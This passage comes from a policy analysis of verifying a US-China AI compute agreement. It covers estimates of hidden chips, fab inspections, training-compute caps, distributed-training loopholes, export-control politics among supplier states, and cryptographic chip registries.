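The table below uses the accounting identity to show how these estimates would change over time if a tenth of the hidden chips wore out each year and new ones arrived at a steady rate through smuggling or undeclared production. The cases are illustrations, not forecasts, and the figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Case | Hidden at the start | Added each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
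|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's stock | 27,000 | 0 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5% of the world's stock, all hidden in China | 300,000 | 0 | 182,000 | 110,000 |
| As many chips as smugglers have delivered | 660,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 243,000 |
| First case, plus a tenth of 2025's smuggling | 27,000 | 48,000 | 205,000 | 313,000 |
| First case, plus 1% of a domestic output of 1 million | 27,000 | 10,000 | 56,000 | 73,000 |
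| First case, plus 1% of a domestic output of 12 million | 27,000 | 120,000 | 489,000 | 768,000 |

In the last case, about 60.7% of the original chips, or 16,000, still work after five years. The chips added since then come to (120,000 ÷ 0.1) × (1 − 0.607), or about 472,000.

The third case uses Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips and is probably too pessimistic, since China could declare many of them.

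The last two cases use the earlier projections of Huawei's output for 2028 and, on optimistic assumptions, for 2030. If 1% of an output of 12 million chips a year went undeclared, the hidden stock would rise above 100,000 within eight months, so how well inspectors had searched for old chips would make little difference.

Keeping the hidden stock below 100,000 permanently would mean limiting new hidden chips to about 10,000 a year. That is 1% of an annual output of 1 million but less than 0.1% of an annual output of 12 million. Inspectors would therefore need to count more accurately as the Chinese industry grew, while foreign suppliers would know less about it.

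A fab could hide 1% of its output by slightly understating its yield. If 35% of its dies worked, it could report 34.65% and send the unreported working dies to a covert project. Foreign analysts could not detect the difference, because their estimates of Chinese yields could be wrong by a factor of two.

### What could replace suppliers' records

Inspectors would have to be inside the fab to catch that lie. They could count the wafers that go in, the good dies that go to packaging and the rejected dies that go to scrap. If a wafer holds 140 dies and 49 go to packaging, 91 should be in the scrap. Inspectors could then test a sample of the scrapped dies to check that they were faulty. Packaging plants would need the same checks, because some chips fail there too.

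Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 fabs worldwide that make leading AI chips. They propose a registry of important plants and a written record each time a component changes hands. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and stock audits to confirm a fab's declared capacity and check that it is not secretly making extra chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes similar inspections and also suggests continuous monitoring of fabs.

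Scher and Thiergart think a fab inspection system could be running in under a year. But they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their time estimates.

Baker outlined a broader system in 2023. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and of the machines that make them. Chips good enough for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, warehouses or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large number of chips anywhere else would be a violation.

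Tracking chipmaking machines would help inspectors notice a secret fab. Secret fabs are a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for leading AI chips today. Such a fab would be too big and complicated, and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Undeclared production at a known fab is the more realistic danger.

Most of the replacements for suppliers' records need the Chinese government's cooperation.

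| Method | What it can reveal | Does it need Beijing's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in Chinese fabs | Undeclared output | Yes |
| Inventory of chipmaking machines | Secret fabs and unexplained capacity | Not for foreign makers' sales records, but yes for Chinese-made machines and visits |
| Surprise inspections | Hidden chips at a suspected site | Yes |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Yes, because Chinese utilities hold them |
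| Aircraft and drones | Cooling equipment in more detail | Yes, unless they fly covertly |
| Satellites | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | No |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Any kind of violation | No |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Not strictly, but Beijing can punish them |

The methods that could count chips all need the inspected country's consent. Without it, the United States would again have to rely on satellites, spies and occasional defectors, while China could still learn a lot from America's openness. China's advantage in hiding projects would return as Chinese factories replaced foreign ones.

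China would have consented to some inspections by signing the agreement, but it might later restrict them, as Iran did in 2021. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If China removed the cameras from a fab, the United States would know within days that something was wrong, even though it could not tell how many chips were going uncounted. This would deter China from openly breaking the agreement, but it would not help against a government that left the cameras running and found a way round them.

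Electricity records are also of limited use for finding hidden projects. A steady load of 10 megawatts would show up in a utility's records, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would need to visit each suspicious site to find out what it was.

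### How many chips would be dangerous

Whether 27,000 hidden H100-equivalents would matter depends on what an agreement is meant to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with strict caps, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

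An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision the treaty uses. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert project achieved 40% of that speed and that each H100-equivalent was an H100.

| Cap on training, in operations | H100s needed to exceed it in 100 days | Time for 27,000 H100s | Time for 300,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 300 | 1 day | 2 hours |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 11 days | 1 day |
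| 10^27 | 290,000 | 3 years | 3 months |

Locating 98.5% of chips would be far from enough to enforce the lowest cap, so the draft treaty requires much closer tracking. It bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A cluster at that limit would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. With a cap of 10^27 operations, locating 98.5% of China's chips could be enough, but locating 98.5% of the world's probably would not.

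Under Plan A, by contrast, declared projects would keep growing under supervision, so a covert project would matter mainly if it overtook them. The AI Futures Project calculated, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar effect, in which developers with the most computing power tend to keep the best models even when everyone has the same algorithms.

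The same hidden cluster would therefore be more dangerous under a halt than under Plan A, because a covert project could pass the halted projects with fairly few chips. But Plan A's declared chips would give both countries far more computing to race with if the agreement collapsed.

### Better algorithms

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

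Suppose 290,000 H100s are enough to do something dangerous when an agreement starts, and a covert project has 27,000. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the project's remaining chips would be enough in under two and a half years, even if a tenth wore out annually. If the agreement slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, this would take almost eight years. Halving the number of hidden chips at the start would delay the project by only about eight months at the faster rate. Slowing research might therefore help verification more than finding another few thousand chips.

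A covert project might not keep up with that rate by itself, because developers often need a lot of computing to find and test new methods, but it would benefit from anything that others published. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that AI could also speed up the research. The draft treaty would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects, but a research team is even easier to hide than a rack of chips.

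Plan A slows some algorithmic progress but keeps research open to the public. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader objected that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict publication and have Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it secretly.

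The reply identifies a limit that better records can't overcome. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that agreements between countries that distrust each other become impossible once a dangerous model needs only the kind of computer a university might own. It would then matter little whether the hidden chips came from Nvidia or Huawei.

### Training spread over many sites

A covert project could also divide its chips among small sites and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. They suggest that a government would gladly pay 30% more for this than for a single site, though the figure is only illustrative. Google has trained models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. Most experiments with slower connections have been small.

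MIRI found a gap in its own draft treaty. A government could have collected thousands of chips in groups just below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and linked them over the internet. The treaty already banned this, but anyone caught with one group could have denied that it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks that extrapolates from published experiments to larger sizes that nobody has tried. To address the gap, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per group. It estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires a cheater to use five times as many sites.

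The memory limit would affect Huawei's chips too. About 20 Ascend 910Cs have the computing power of 16 H100s, but only ten would fit under the limit, because each has 128 gigabytes of memory. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13,000 separate groups of ten. Technicians would have to set up and repair them, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that an operation that large could stay secret.

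However, a government that thought inspectors were unlikely to find its sites could ignore the limit and build larger ones. It could put 100,000 H100-equivalents in 100 sites of 1,000 each. Anyone who went inside a site would easily see the violation, but from above its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. The project would need 100 maintenance crews instead of thousands. In the United States, a local reporter could look into each site's building permits and electricity contracts, but China could prevent that kind of reporting.

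## What governments' conduct shows about accepting supplier-based verification

Most ways of counting hidden Chinese chips require Beijing's consent. Using suppliers' records requires less of it, but they help only if China buys chips that foreigners can trace and the supplier states agree to share what they know. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept verification based on such records. The closest evidence is how governments have handled AI chip sales since early 2025.

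### China turned down chips that Nvidia could have counted

By September 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that very few had arrived and that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

If the companies had bought the maximum, China would have gained about 750,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and not far below what it expects Huawei to make in 2026. Nvidia would have known the first buyer of every chip. The Chinese government turned down these purchases when Huawei could not make enough chips for its customers.

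China's objections go back to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in them. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any. But the regulator was objecting to roughly the feature needed to track chips after sale. Nvidia has since announced compulsory tracking software for some foreign customers, which makes the suspicion easier to defend, although those customers run the software themselves and know about it.

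Chinese officials then discouraged purchases more widely. According to press reports, they urged companies in August 2025 to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, they reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese firms. The government did not publish the equipment target. Chinese toolmakers accounted for only 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, so most fabs were probably still short of the target.

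Fear of surveillance can't explain all of this. A ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres also protects Huawei's sales, and an etching machine from California doesn't track AI chips. Industrial policy explains the whole pattern better, though security is a real but smaller motive. If spying were the main worry, China might accept an agreement that used tracking hardware its own engineers could inspect, but no change to Nvidia's chips would satisfy a government that wants to stop buying them.

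These decisions still fall short of a refusal to be verified. Under an agreement, China would get something in return, such as limits on American AI projects, whereas buying H200s offered it only the chips, and the American government might cut off the supply again.

### American policy has been hard to rely on

That fear has some basis.

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's legal access |
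|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department stops enforcing a worldwide licensing rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department says Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences | Tighter |
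| November 2026 | The department restricts computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

At least one of these changes seems to have been accidental. The Biden administration issued the worldwide rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) explains that dropping the rule left an opening for Chinese subsidiaries in other countries to buy Nvidia's best chips. The department took a year to close that opening.

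The H200 decision came closest to the verified exports that Baker and colleagues proposed. In January 2026 BIS, the American export-control agency, replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions included enough supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on the customer and on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A proclamation the same week put a 25% tariff on imports of the chips when the final customer was outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

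A laboratory that tests every shipment could also record each chip's identity. This scheme might therefore have produced a good register of legal sales, but there were almost no sales to record. In February, an American official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling them under licence.

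According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold of 12 million, measured as a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could reliably detect violations involving fewer than thousands of chips, so Washington is already asking cloud companies abroad for finer control than an agreement would probably need. However, the administration was not united behind the rule. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which agencies don't usually point out about their own regulations.

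Congress wants to make the restrictions harder to reverse. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in response to the H200 decision, and Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes a draft that covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to Forkast. The current version would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

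The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. Negotiators have softened its repair rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. This change is better for verification because ASML's engineers could still visit the machines.

Congressional leaders planned to pass both bills, along with the Chip Security Act and its tracking requirements, as part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) said the Nvidia scandal had improved the bills' chances. But Senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and has said it may have to wait until next year (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). A year earlier, lawmakers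 made a late decision to leave out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, after Nvidia and the White House opposed it (Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*).

The AI Overwatch Act would keep from China the chips that Nvidia can track best. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's tracking software can verify a chip only if it is a Blackwell or newer. The government could still license the H200, which the software does not cover. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit China's computing power, but an agreement offering good chips in exchange for tracking would have to wait until Congress changed the law or the ban ended.

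### Do sales make China easier to watch?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that restricting sales to China hurts American companies without slowing Chinese AI, according to The Next Web. He wants American customers to get the best chips first and Chinese customers to get competitive ones. Someone could extend this argument to verification by adding that a foreign company can confirm the existence of every Nvidia chip sold openly in China, and that each of these sales takes one away from Huawei.

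In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, by contrast, Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Nvidia of undercutting American technological leadership and suggests that its chips could end up with China's military. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. Critics of sales generally add that Beijing will build its own chip industry whatever Nvidia does, so selling it chips gives China computing power without creating lasting dependence.

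The record supports Huang's side on counting chips. The high end of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's legal chip imports is only 1.4 times the low end, compared with 7 times for smuggled chips. But a count of sales doesn't show where the chips went afterwards.

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that selling chips to China slows Chinese chipmaking. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, and it kept pushing companies towards Chinese chips in 2025 and 2026 while Washington was offering American ones. Huawei also has more orders than it can fill, so for now an H200 sold to Alibaba would probably add to China's total supply of AI chips and leave Huawei's sales about the same. If some companies did switch to Nvidia, the government could buy the Huawei Ascend chips they no longer wanted, and foreign suppliers would have no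 record of those chips.

Critics of sales have a strong case that the chips would have increased China's capability. ChinaTalk's median estimates put about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so the full 750,000 H200s would have raised the total by about 40%. Those chips would have remained in China even if an agreement later collapsed.

Whether sales would increase or reduce the number of hidden chips depends on what they replace:

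Change in hidden chips = (chips sold × share that later disappears) − (unseen chips replaced × share of those that would have been hidden)

If 2% of the 750,000 H200s later disappeared, that would add 15,000 hidden chips. If 10% of the unseen chips they replaced would otherwise have gone to a covert project, the sales would have to replace at least 150,000 unseen chips to offset this. Both percentages are invented, but replacing that many seems hard. Huawei would sell its chips anyway, so most of the replaced chips would have to be smuggled ones. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than the H200, so buyers who want them have little reason to settle for an H200.

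This evidence is hard to interpret because both governments were restricting the trade at once. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's wish to build its own chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But we can infer little about what companies wanted from how few chips they ordered under a customs blockade, and there would have been less reason to block the chips if companies had not wanted them. Huawei's output is also a poor measure, because separate American controls on memory have held it back.

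American officials also made the offer less attractive. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that the remark had insulted senior Chinese leaders and contributed to the guidance against the H20. China has not had a dependable offer of good chips since 2022, so nobody knows whether one would have slowed its push for self-reliance.

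### The suppliers have different interests

The US government can't run supplier-side verification alone. Most of the public argument among supplier countries is about the Netherlands, whose government has promised to do everything in its power to stop the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged two days of talks in Washington in December. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, but the Dutch cabinet also objects because it believes the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. It thinks the bill goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to settle export restrictions by consultation.

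A government that resents American orders to stop selling might still agree to report what it sells. It would probably insist on holding the records itself and having a vote on who else could read them.

Japan has similar commercial interests through Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon. It also learned early that depending on China can be risky. In 2010, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over islands in the East China Sea.

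For counting AI chips, though, South Korea and Taiwan matter more than either, because records from memory and processor makers give a much tighter upper limit on the number of chips than toolmakers' records do. Both governments are more exposed to Chinese pressure than the Dutch government is.

South Korea is exposed partly because its chipmakers have factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, so China could punish either company for handing over its customer records. The United States has also put pressure on them by replacing their standing permission to send American tools to those plants with approvals that they must renew each year.

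Taiwan's problem is more serious because China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. An attack or blockade could stop most of the world's production of AI processors, while SMIC's fabs on the mainland kept running. The American lead in new chips would shrink just as relations between the United States and China were at their worst, and an agreement that relied on controlling future supply would become much less effective. Taiwan may also not want too much of TSMC's production to move abroad, since other countries' dependence on its chips gives them a reason to defend it.

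There is also a diplomatic obstacle, because Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would not sign a treaty with it. This one looks solvable, since the IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades even though Taiwan is not a member, and a chip agency could make a similar arrangement.

China can also apply pressure. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in chipmaking tools, cars and weapons. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the rule for a year, and the United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

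The blacklist rule was meant to stop banned firms from buying through subsidiaries, one of the main ways buyers deceive suppliers. China's hold on minerals therefore helped weaken supplier-side enforcement. Beijing has kept up the pressure since, denouncing the three chip bills in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

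An embargo fails if one important supplier keeps selling, whereas a count based on suppliers' records loses accuracy more gradually as suppliers withhold them. If the Netherlands withheld its records, a verifier could still use memory sales. If South Korea withheld its records, the verifier would still have TSMC's count of processors, but its only memory records would come from Micron, which has less than a fifth of the market.

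Unpredictable American policy makes cooperation harder to sustain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's policy changes unsettle industrial planning, particularly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It also argues that chips may not be a permanent chokepoint, because developers can get more from the same hardware through better algorithms. Better cooperation among suppliers would not address this second objection.

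### The talks between Trump and Xi

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they talked about AI safety but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up. In Washington in September, they agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave American regulation "exactly where it is". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* gives a more positive account of the same meeting.

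Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left their disputes over chips unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) adds that they reached no new agreement on rare earths either. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

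Suppliers' records couldn't be used to verify any of these commitments. A list of chips can't show whether an officer approved a missile launch, and a notification system depends on each government reporting honestly. Governments often begin with such measures because they are easy, and the dialogue could eventually lead to limits on things inspectors can count. But China has shown little interest in a cap so far. When American AI companies proposed a slowdown in September, Beijing called it fearmongering.

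### What Beijing would not see

If China changed its mind and agreed to a cap, Washington would learn a good deal from supplier records about the foreign chips in China. Beijing would learn very little new from them, because its concern would be the chips in the United States.

American holdings are also much larger than China's, so verifying both with the same accuracy would protect China less. The five biggest American owners alone have roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. If 1% of that went missing, a covert project could have 140,000, while 1% of the chips inside China would be 18,000. To give Beijing the same assurance as Washington, inspectors would have to account for American chips about eight times as accurately as Chinese ones.

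Some American chips are never sold. Google designs its TPUs and puts most of them in its own data centres, so the designer's and owner's records belong to the same company. The independent evidence would come from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, so Beijing would be relying on firms in Taiwan and in South Korea, a US military ally.

The United States could reply that supplier records only give it information comparable to what China already gets from American openness. That argument is fair for commercial projects but weaker for classified ones, since American companies kept quiet about the PRISM surveillance programme for years.

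The United States could also use the same supply chain to cut China off, a power that Beijing does not get from reading newspapers. Even if Washington regards control of the supply chain as making up for Chinese secrecy, Beijing could see it as a new American advantage that grows as China buys more chips.

### Possible remedies and their costs

A registry of both countries' chips, audited jointly, would deal with the imbalance most directly. The obvious objection is that a list of American data centres would also be a list of targets. Cryptography can reduce the risk. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes commitments, which identify a piece of data without revealing it. A registry could use them as follows:

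1. Each country lists its chips and their locations, then computes a digital fingerprint of every entry. It mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can work out the entry by guessing.
2. It gives the other side the fingerprints, which reveal how many entries there are but not where the chips are.
3. Inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the country reveals those entries only.
4. Inspectors confirm that each entry matches its fingerprint, then visit the site to check the chip.

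The country can't alter an entry after handing over its fingerprint. But with 1,500 checks, inspectors would soon learn the location of nearly every large data centre, because that is where most chips are. Most of those sites are already public, so the checks would mainly expose military and intelligence sites, which both governments would want to exempt. An exemption large enough to hold 100,000 chips would defeat the purpose of the registry. Inspectors would also still have to compare the registry's total with factory output to detect chips that a country had left off it.

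Open hardware designs address the fear of backdoors. If the two countries developed a small tracking processor together and published its design, Chinese engineers could check that it did nothing except identify the chip. Both sides would also have to check that the factory had followed the design. Each could cut open random devices from every batch and compare the circuits with the plans. If 5% of a batch had alterations, examining 60 devices would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This destroys the samples and takes skilled work, and careful alterations might still escape notice. Nvidia would refuse to publish the design of the AI chip itself, so China would have to accept a trusted device attached to a processor it can't inspect.

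Checking what a chip does raises the same problem of trust. Harack says that recent Nvidia chips can already run computations on private data without revealing the data, and that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. It may be good enough for commercial models, but Harack would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers did not plan for attackers that strong. The proposed alternative is a secure data centre that both governments oversee, where each could test the other's records of its computing. The tests could also stay secret, so that neither side could prepare for them. Harack expects a full system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

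Reciprocal access to fabs would let each side count chips without relying on the other's companies. Chinese inspectors would count processors leaving the plants that supply the United States, and American inspectors would do the same at SMIC and CXMT. The United States has more reason to want this access as Chinese factories replace foreign suppliers.

The burden of inspections would fall mostly on TSMC, which has far more to lose from industrial spying than SMIC does. Inspectors could stay out of the production lines and count only what enters and leaves the fab, much as they did at missile plants under the 1987 missile treaty. That would protect most manufacturing secrets but make it harder to detect false reports of a fab's yield.

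Taiwan would have to agree to inspections, and its government seems very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from a third country might be acceptable to both Taiwan and China. TSMC also makes some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona, where the United States could admit Chinese inspectors without settling Taiwan's status. However, they would see only a fraction of the chips that American companies buy.
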